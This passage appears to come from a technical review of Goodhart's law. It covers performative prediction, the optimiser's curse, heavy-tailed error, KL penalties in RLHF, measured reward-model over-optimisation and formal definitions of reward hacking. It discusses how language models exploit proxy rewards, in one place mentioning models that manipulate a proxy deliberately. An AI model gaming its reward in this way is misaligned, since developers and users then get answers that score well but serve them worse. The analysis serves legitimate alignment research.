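The corrected predictions are accurate, but people still bear the cost of gaming, which no longer gains them anything. In the example, this cost is 0.25 per person, in the same units as the prediction. They cannot stop, because the formula assumes that they game and would give an honest person too low a prediction. Statisticians who care only about accuracy limit coefficients less than a planner who also counted this cost would. Averaging several models reduces the cost, and averaging two that rely on entirely different characteristics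 can halve it.

Goodhart himself co-wrote a proof that a regularity can survive being used. But the proof needs strong assumptions. The statistician has to know what gaming costs, and in the main results everyone faces the same cost function. When people differ in ways the statistician cannot see, as in Frankel and Kartik's model, adjusting the formula cannot recover all the lost information.

### When retraining settles

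Many organisations fit a model, use it, collect new data and fit it again, rather than calculating people's responses in advance. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) ask when this process settles. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

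A model is stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Suppose a website forecasts tomorrow's travel time on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is high. If the forecast is f minutes, the actual time is 60 − 0.5f when drivers respond weakly and 100 − 1.5f when they respond strongly. A forecast of 40 minutes is stable in both cases. If the website starts at 44 and always uses the latest travel time as its next forecast, it gets:

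| Drivers' response | Start | 1st update | 2nd update | 3rd update | 4th update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 44 | 38 | 41 | 39.5 | 40.25 |
| Strong | 44 | 34 | 49 | 26.5 | 60.25 |

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The loss is the penalty for wrong predictions. Its minimum curvature, γ, must be positive, so that the loss rises faster and faster as the model moves away from the best one. The slope of the loss must also change smoothly with the model and the data, at a rate of at most β. With squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. For the weak response ε is 0.5, and for the strong one it is 1.5.

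If any of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge, and Perdomo and colleagues construct examples for each. There may be no stable point. For example, if everybody goes to a bar when it is forecast to be less than half full, and nobody goes otherwise, every forecast is wrong and retraining alternates between "full" and "empty" forever.

The condition applies only when the model is retrained on the latest data alone. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) show in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds. With the strong response, for instance, the website could average the last two travel times from the second update on. Its forecasts would then be 44, 34, 41.5, 43.4, 36.3 and 40.2, and would gradually settle at 40.

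A stable model is not always the most accurate one. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, an event becomes more likely when the model predicts it more confidently. With suitable numbers, the stable model predicts a 75% chance and the event happens 75% of the time. A model that predicts 83% raises the actual chance to 77%. It is overconfident, but its average squared error is slightly lower, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because raising the chance makes the outcome more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and the most accurate models are close together when the data respond only weakly to the model.

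Neither model is necessarily good for the people it affects, because accuracy is itself a proxy for good outcomes. If a bank charges high interest rates that cause the defaults its model predicts, the model can be stable and accurate even though a different one would have left borrowers better off.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that using the same model twice always produces the same data. This is doubtful when people are still learning to game the model. For example, accountants may keep finding new ways around a tax rule that has stayed the same for ten years. The data then shift under an unchanged model, a case the theorem does not cover.

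Performative prediction requires only that the data depend on the model, so it could cover Manheim and Garrabrant's windmills as well as people. The gaming results are narrower. They describe equilibria in which agents know the rule, want a higher score and can act to get one, so they do not apply to objects that do not respond. Sorting apples by weight, for example, does not make them heavier. If the heaviest apples taste disappointing, the fault lies in using weight to measure taste.

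## Selecting hard on an imperfect measure

A buyer who picks the heaviest apples can be disappointed even though apples can't game the measure. One reason is the regressional mechanism, in which selecting for a high score also selects for error. In the simplest case, we can calculate the size of this effect exactly.

### The best of a thousand

Suppose every option has a true value V and a score U = V + X, where X is the measurement error. V and X are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because they have the same distribution, each accounts for half of any given score on average. The expected V is therefore U/2, so an option that scores 4 has an expected V of 2.

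If the variances differ, V's expected share of the score is Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)). For example, if the error X has three times the variance of V, V's expected share is a quarter.

An optimiser now picks the option with the highest score out of 1,000. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24. The scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 3.24 = 4.58. The winner's true value averages half of that, 2.29, whereas selecting by a perfect measure would have given an option worth 3.24 on average.

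| Options compared | Winner's score U | Winner's true value V | V with a perfect measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Selecting from more options always helps here. However many there are, choosing by the noisy measure yields 71% of the true value that choosing by a perfect one would. But the more options there are, the more the winner's score overstates its true value, by 1.09 with ten options and by 2.72 with 10,000.

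### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this overstatement in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of each option and recommend the highest. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the decision maker should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate. In one of their examples, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* entry, three options are each worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their figures and confirmed that the shortfall shrinks as the true values move further apart, because a clearly better option tends to be chosen for its true value rather than for error in its estimate.

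They recommend adjusting each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected beforehand, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In the example with 1,000 options, this means halving every score. Halving doesn't change the order, so the same option still wins, but the decision maker now expects 2.29 and gets that on average.

The adjustment can also change which action is chosen when some estimates are noisier than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, a page from an online reference work that covers AI alignment, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate belongs to one of the bad actions about nine times in ten. Suppose the analyst knows that the values of actions of this kind have a mean of zero and a standard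 deviation of $20. The adjustment then multiplies the precise estimates by 0.99 and the noisy ones by 0.04. A typical winning estimate of $96 for a bad action shrinks to about $4, while the highest estimate for a good action stays at about $12.

This works only if the analyst's prior expectations and estimates of the noise are accurate. As the Arbital page points out, a search over a very wide range of options will also tend to find any flaws in those expectations and estimates.

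The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the page's title, "Goodhart's curse", for the combination of the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law. He claims that a powerful optimiser of U will unintentionally seek out options where U exceeds V. He is right about the gap between U and V, but the gap can widen while V rises, as it does in the table above. The page credits Scott Garrabrant with observing that choosing the highest U is normally still the best way to get a high V. It also says that nobody had convincingly set out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse.

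### Why the tails decide

A high score can come from a high true value (V), a large error (X) or some of each. If V and X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, an even split is the most likely explanation. A score of 8 is about nine million times as likely to come from V = 4 and X = 4 as from V = 0 and X = 8.

A heavy-tailed error reverses this. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. One enormous error is then more likely than a moderately large error together with an exceptional V. Suppose V is still standard normal but the error follows Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which resembles a bell curve in the middle but has a tail that shrinks only as 1/x³. The expected V at each score is then:

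| Score U | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected V, normal error | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| Expected V, heavy-tailed error | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

In the heavy-tailed case, an option that scores 20 is worth less on average than one that scores 2. An optimiser who knew how the errors were distributed would prefer an option that scores about 3.

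In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work out several such cases. They assume that the error is independent of V, keep only the highest-scoring options, and ask what happens as this share approaches zero. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation between U and V among the remaining options falls to about zero, and strong if it becomes negative.

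| True goal V | Error | Result of ever harder selection |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | V rises to a plateau |
| Normal | Normal | V keeps rising, and the correlation slowly falls to zero |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | V rises, then falls back to its unselected mean |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than V's | The correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail than V's | The correlation becomes negative |

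The plateau in the first row arises because an exponential error is memoryless, meaning that its expected excess over any level it has passed is the same, however high the level. If the error averages 0.1, the selected options have an average V of 0.90 at every cut-off above 1. If the error averages 1, the plateau is at 0.58, barely above the unselected mean of 0.5.

For the third row, suppose that the error is at least 0.1 and exceeds any larger x with probability (0.1/x)³. Options that score above 1.1 have an average V of 0.92. Raising the cut-off to 2 reduces this to 0.67, and raising it to 10 reduces it to 0.53. At a cut-off of 10, the error must be at least 9 even for options with the highest V, so V has little effect on which options pass.

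El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn, based on the power-law case, that if U and V have an overall correlation of 0.99, keeping less than the top 14% can be counter-productive. They think keeping the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. These thresholds are far too strict as a general rule. In the example with 1,000 normal options, the correlation is only 0.71, yet choosing the top 0.1% is better than choosing the top 1%.

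A fall in correlation is therefore poor evidence that selection has stopped working. Among the very top scorers, the scores are all nearly the same, so they can't explain much of the remaining variation in V, even if all of these options are excellent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, adopt definitions that take account of this:

- No Goodhart: the correlation stays positive and V approaches its maximum.
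- Benign: the correlation falls to zero, but V still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: V stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: V approaches its minimum.

The normal example is benign by these definitions. The power-law case in which V returns to its unselected mean is only weak, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang called it strong.

### A floor under independent error

Independent error can make selection useless, but on average it cannot make selection worse than choosing at random. To prove this, suppose the optimiser accepts every option that scores at least t, and let p(v) be the chance of acceptance for an option with true value v. Such an option needs an error of at least t − v. Since the error does not depend on v, a higher v only makes this easier, so p(v) never falls as v rises. Now take two options at random, with true values v₁ and v₂. The product

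(v₁ − v₂)(p(v₁) − p(v₂))

is never negative, because the more valuable option has at least as good a chance of acceptance. The average of this product is twice the covariance of V and p(V), so the covariance cannot be negative either. Writing E for an average, we get

E[V | accepted] = E[V p(V)] / E[p(V)] ≥ E[V].

The proof makes no assumption about tails. It also applies to any other selection rule under which a higher score never reduces an option's chance of being chosen, such as choosing the best of n.

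The floor applies to the average V of everything the optimiser accepts, so a particular score can still indicate a below-average V. Suppose V is 0 or 1, the error is 0 or 10, and all four combinations are equally likely. An option that scores exactly 10 must have V = 0. But an optimiser that accepts every option scoring at least 10 also accepts those at 11, which have V = 1, so the average V of what it accepts is 0.5, the same as without selection.

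If the error depends on V, p(v) can fall as v rises, and the floor disappears. Majka and El-Mhamdi study the case where V and the error are both normal but correlated. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Above a high cut-off m, the average V is then approximately

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives m/2, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that V has a larger variance than the error, and conclude that Goodhart's law remains benign under dependence when both tails are light. The conclusion can fail without that assumption. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so raising the cut-off by one point lowers the average V by a quarter of a point, even though both tails are light.

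They also construct a strong case, in which V averages 1 without selection and large errors mostly accompany small values of V. At a cut-off 100 times the smallest possible error, the average V is about 0.0001 if the error's tail shrinks as 1/x², and about 0.000001 if it shrinks as 1/x³. The average is lower with the lighter tail because their construction then ties large errors more tightly to low values of V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that V can fall without limit when the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of V.

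El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose designer underestimates how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 random settings of the system, the designer's measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The setting that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored only 986 on the true goal, while another setting scored 56,539 on the true goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this result as suggestive, not as evidence about real recommender systems.

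### KL penalties and heavy tails

Developers of language models try to control such errors by limiting how far a model may move from its starting point. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a network that scores answers by how much people would like them. The developer then trains the language model to earn a high score, U. A policy, written π, is the set of probabilities with which the language model gives each possible answer. To keep it close to the starting policy π₀, developers usually maximise

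average U − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the answers that the new policy gives, and it is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, which is 1.44 bits. Choosing the best of n answers costs ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, or 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000.

If scores are normally distributed, selection that shifts the distribution by K nats of KL divergence can raise the average score by at most √(2K) standard deviations. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof of this kind of bound. Picking the best of 1,000 samples shifts the distribution by about 5.9 nats, and it raises the average score by 3.24 standard deviations, against a limit of 3.44.

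For heavy-tailed scores there is no such limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that some policies then achieve an average score as high as one likes with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The trick is to give an extremely high-scoring answer very occasionally. Suppose the starting policy's answers score above t with probability 1/t², and the new policy gives such answers more often:

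| Threshold t | Share above t at the start | Share above t afterwards | Gain in average score | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | At least 10 | 0.082 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | At least 10 | 0.0013 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in a million | At least 10 | 0.000017 |

If V is light-tailed, such a small change in the policy can hardly affect V's average, so almost all of the gain in the score must be error. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the score is arbitrarily high but the answers are no better than before training.

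They prove that these policies exist, not that training will find them. With an ordinary penalty, they think training is more likely to increase both the score and the KL divergence, in which case V may also rise. They are more worried about developers holding the KL divergence at a fixed target, because the policy can then raise its score only by using that amount of divergence more efficiently, and one way to do so is to make rare errors more extreme.

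The paper also shows that the problem can arise without a KL penalty. If the optimiser accepts every answer that scores above a cut-off, and the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the cut-off rises, the average V of the accepted answers approaches the average for unselected answers. If the error is independent but its tail is light enough, the average V grows without limit, provided that V has no maximum.

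To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for texts that Starling would score extremely highly. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

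This is reasonable evidence that those two models had light tails within the range of the search. But the search could not cover all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, and it could measure only the tail of the score, not the tail of the error. Light-tailed scores usually, but not always, mean light-tailed errors.

Light tails are also not enough without independence. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, V is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 if V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of V. Yet almost all very high scores come from options with V between −1 and 1, since only those have errors, so harder selection cannot keep raising V. Kwa and colleagues say the average V of the selected options approaches 0 as the cut-off rises, but it approaches 1, because an option with V close to 1 needs a smaller error to reach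 the cut-off.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Kwa and colleagues had to reconcile their finding of light tails with an earlier OpenAI experiment in which too much optimisation did make answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reported that experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring V at every stage would have taken a very large number of human judgements, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models as proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

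They optimised in two ways, by choosing the best of n answers and by reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gold score R:

- Best of n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the method, and this β is not the strength of the penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at d = 2, or 4 nats, equivalent to choosing the best of about 150 answers. It would return to its starting value at 16 nats, the best of about 24 million.

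Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had. Optimising against larger proxies produced higher gold scores and a smaller decline, and β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

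One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. The best of 30,000 was a pothole. The gold score is also doubtful here, because it was higher for the pothole than for the sponge.

Independent, normally distributed error cannot explain the decline, because with such error V would rise steadily with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal mechanism. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues similarly suggest that the error depends on V. If the fitted curves held far enough, the gold score would also fall below its starting point,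 which independent error could not cause.

Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given KL divergence, but not the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was the same as that of stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same results, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

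The main limitation is that another model supplied the "true" score. Gao and colleagues measured how far a proxy diverges from that model, but not how far that model diverges from what people want. If people prefer answers that merely look correct, optimising a proxy that matches their judgements perfectly could still produce wrong answers. Gao and colleagues also did not expect their models to be able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

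### Later measurements

Some newer training methods adjust the language model directly to people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require a separate proxy that somebody could inspect or replace. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length is at most part of the explanation. Their true score was the share of comparisons that an answer won when GPT-4 was the judge, so it also came from a model.

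Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. They prove that with M comparisons and a budget of K nats, no policy can raise the average true score by more than

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true scores and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof assumes that true scores are independent and normally distributed. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about the quality of the rest. The policy therefore cannot do better than the best of the relevant answers among those 2M, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. If p is one half, doubling the limit that the data impose would mean going from 100 comparisons to about 100 million.

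To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score that each proxy reached grew roughly in line with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The fit for ln M was almost as good, at 99.0%, and slightly better than for √(ln M) when the labels contained random mistakes. The evidence that returns to data diminish sharply is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

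Aouad and colleagues recommend that developers let the KL budget grow with ln(pM), because a larger budget brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. The theorem supports the first reason but not the second. The proxy in their proof makes the best possible use of the data, so optimising it beyond that point would leave the true score unchanged rather than reduce it. A trained reward model can make systematic mistakes that such a proxy would not.

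They also located each peak in their test by looking at the gold score, which a developer with only the proxy does not have. They selected and reweighted answers from a fixed language model without training it further, and they leave tests with human preferences and with trained policies to future work.

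## Maximising an objective that leaves something out

Independent error in the proxy does no harm on average, but an optimiser can do harm when it can raise the proxy by using up something else that people value.

Suppose a town has 10 hectares of land, of which 2 are housing, 2 are parks and 6 are unused. The residents' true goal is V = ln a + ln b, where a is the area of housing and b the area of parks, so each extra hectare of either is worth less than the one before. The town tells a planner to maximise housing, which makes the proxy U = a:

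| Housing a (the proxy U) | Parks b | Unused land | True goal V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 2.30 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 0 | −2.30 |

The planner builds on the unused land first, and V doubles. After that, only the parks are left to build on, and V starts to fall at once. It drops below its starting value when 0.42 hectares of park remain, and is well below zero when only 100 square metres remain. The best plan would have been 5 hectares of each, with V at 3.22.

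This is the extremal mechanism. Anyone who studied the town while it still had spare land would have found that V rose whenever housing did. The relationship was real, but it depended on that land, which the planner used up.

The example also shows how a trade-off can make a proxy worse than an irrelevant one. Maximising the number of words in the town's motto would have left V at 1.39. Maximising housing pushes V below that, even though residents value housing, because the land for it comes out of the parks.

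### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general result of this kind. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world as a list of attributes that people value, such as housing and parks, and assume that:

- V depends on every attribute and rises continuously with each.
- U depends on only some of the attributes and rises continuously with each of those.
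- The attributes share limited resources. Total cost rises with every attribute and has to stay within a limit.
- Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.
- The optimiser eventually brings U to its highest feasible value, or raises it without limit if it has no maximum.

They first show that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly without changing U, then spend the freed resources on something U includes. Losing an omitted attribute need not be bad, since a town might be happy without parks.

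The main theorem also requires compactness. For any level of V, the set of states that reach that level within the resource limit, whether or not they respect the floors, must be compact. Roughly, this means that if any attribute keeps growing or shrinking without bound, the state eventually exceeds the resource limit or V falls below that level.

If compactness holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes V down to any given level or lower, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum value. If compactness fails, an optimiser can maximise at least one incomplete proxy without this happening.

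The town meets the condition if we take ln a and ln b as the attributes so that V has a value everywhere. But making V arbitrarily low can require extreme states. To bring V down to −10, the planner would have to shrink the parks to less than the area of a sheet of A4 paper.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the harm through sensitivity, their term for how much V changes per unit of resources spent on an attribute. At the start, extra housing and extra park each add to V at a rate of 0.5 per hectare. With 8 hectares of housing and 2 of park, the rate is 0.125 for housing and still 0.5 for park, so turning park into housing lowers V. Their sufficient condition for compactness mainly requires each attribute's sensitivity to fall towards zero as the attribute grows.

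Without such diminishing returns, the harm depends on which attribute the proxy omits. If the residents' goal were a + 2b, a planner who ignored parks would still be making a mistake, but one who ignored housing and maximised parks would reach the best possible state. With the logarithms, each attribute becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer, so omitting either one is eventually harmful.

The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and V is the sum of the four. The proxy that the optimiser maximises includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the site starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, so V is 16. As the optimiser shifts resources to revenue and engagement, V rises to 20, when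 all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The site had no spare resources at the start, so V rose at first even though increasing revenue and engagement required reducing diversity and well-being. Any other pair of attributes in the proxy would lead to the same final value of V.

### When the loss has a limit

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) agrees that proxies often fail but argues that compactness does not explain why. One problem is that the theorem requires low floors, and real floors may be high. If the law protects one hectare of park, the planner has to stop at 9 hectares of housing, where V is 2.20, below its peak but above its starting value of 1.39.

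The other problem is that compactness rules out any V with a lowest possible value. Neth thinks this excludes reasonable goals, since there may be a limit to how bad things can get, and unbounded utilities cause difficulties of their own in decisions under uncertainty. Two bounded versions of the residents' goal show what difference this makes:

| Housing a | Parks b | ab/(1 + ab) | ln(1 + a) + ln(1 + b) |
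|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.94 | 3.30 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 2.41 |

The first version ranks all states exactly as ln a + ln b does, but its value always lies between 0 and 1. The theorem no longer applies, but the planner does the same thing and the residents like the result no better. Compactness therefore depends on the numbers we assign to outcomes, not just on their ranking. In the second version, parks are useful but not essential, and the town ends up slightly better off than it began, even with almost no park left.

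Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness:

- Minimal Balance: wherever V is as high as it can be, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor.
- Actual Balance: some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state in which it is at its floor is worse than today.

Optimisation drives omitted attributes to their floors, so if Minimal Balance holds, optimisation will miss the best outcome. If Actual Balance holds, optimisation will eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. With the second bounded goal, a town with 10 hectares of housing and no parks scores 2.40. Actual Balance therefore fails for a town that starts with 2 hectares of each, which scores 2.20, but holds for a town that starts with 3 hectares of each, which scores 2.77.

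Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because if losing all the parks is worse than the present, and the planner will remove all the parks, then the planner makes things worse. However, the condition turns a technical requirement about compact sets into a question people can try to answer, namely whether they would rather keep things as they are than lose the omitted attribute altogether. The condition also works for bounded goals.

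A proxy can still be the sensible choice. Neth distinguishes the loss compared with the best possible outcome from the loss compared with the present. With the original goal and one protected hectare of park, the first loss is 3.22 − 2.20 = 1.02. The second is 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81, which is a gain. If measuring what residents want would itself cause the town a loss of more than 1.02, maximising housing is the better option.

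These results all assume that the optimiser can give up the omitted attribute to get more of what the proxy measures. Suppose instead that every new hectare of housing must come with a new hectare of park. The planner then goes from 2 hectares of each to 5 of each, where V reaches its maximum of 3.22. The proxy still omits parks, but this does no harm because the planner cannot trade them for housing.

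The theorem and the balance conditions also concern only where optimisation ends. Neth accepts that they imply nothing about how quickly it gets there without further assumptions about the path it takes.

### Reward functions that never disagree

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and its value is the expected total reward from following it, usually with less weight on later rewards. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a designer can be certain that if one policy has a higher value than another under the proxy reward, it doesn't have a lower value under the true reward.

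"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if switching between policies in the set can raise the value under one function and lower it under the other. In its example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. A policy with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of those two rooms, and leaving the kitchen dirty cancels at most 1 of that gain. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot will prefer a clean attic, worth 1 to the owner, to a clean bedroom and kitchen, worth 2.

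Getting the weights wrong can have the same effect. Suppose the proxy counts every room as 1. If the kitchen is really worth 2 and the other two rooms are worth 1 and 1.5, the pair is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning only the kitchen is better than cleaning the other two rooms, but the proxy ranks it lower.

The answer changes again if the robot can act at random. Take the proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom, which was unhackable when the robot either cleaned a room or didn't:

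| Policy | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and the attic half the time | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy now favours the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies contains some policy and all small variations on it, including random ones, two reward functions avoid this problem, and so are unhackable, only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

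We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Its value is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards, so each reward function has one direction in which value rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ, some small change to the policy raises the proxy value and lowers the true value. Suppose the directions are 10 degrees apart and a change in any direction is equally likely. Then 1 in 18 of the changes that raise the proxy value will lower the true value.

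Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy does not help, and neither does considering only nearly deterministic ones, because each set still contains all the small variations on some policy.

A finite list of policies is different, because the list may not include any of the harmful steps. Skalse and colleagues claimed that for any reward function and any finite list with at least two distinct policies, there is a proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent or trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy can only agree with the true ranking, reverse it or rank the two equally, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial, respectively.

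Skalse and colleagues conclude that reward functions learned from data are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". The first claim follows from the theorem, but the second is too strong. Two rewards are hackable if they rank a single pair of policies in opposite orders, even if no training process would ever move from one policy to the other. The definition also treats the proxy and the true reward alike. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot that could in principle solve climate change. Doing so would score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, which makes the pair hackable but is no cause for concern. They also write that hackability is far from guaranteeing that hacking will occur.

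A designer may only need a proxy that is unhackable on a small set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same definition to two policies, a reference policy and the best policy for the repaired proxy. If the proxy and the true reward are unhackable on this set, the second policy cannot beat the reference on the proxy and do worse on the true reward.

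### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Skalse and colleagues' theorem does not predict which route an optimiser will take. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry to explain why optimisation often helps at first and does harm later.

The action frequencies of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. An optimiser that starts inside this solid moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If this direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest, the true reward rises too. When the optimiser reaches a face, it can't go straight on, so it moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy. This new direction may lower the true reward.

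The town has the same geometry if the true goal is a weighted sum. The planner moves straight towards more housing until the land runs out, then slides along the line a + b = 10. Whether the true goal falls depends on the angle between its direction and that of the proxy:

| Housing and parks | V = a + 2b, 63° from the proxy | V = 2a + b, 27° from the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 and 2 | 12 | 18 |
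| 9 and 1 | 11 | 19 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 20 |

In a larger problem, the optimiser meets one face after another, and turning at each one takes it further from its original direction. Harm therefore becomes more likely as optimisation pressure increases, and less likely as the angle between the two rewards shrinks.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this. The designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The optimiser should stop as soon as its next step would bring

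(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (steepest possible gain).

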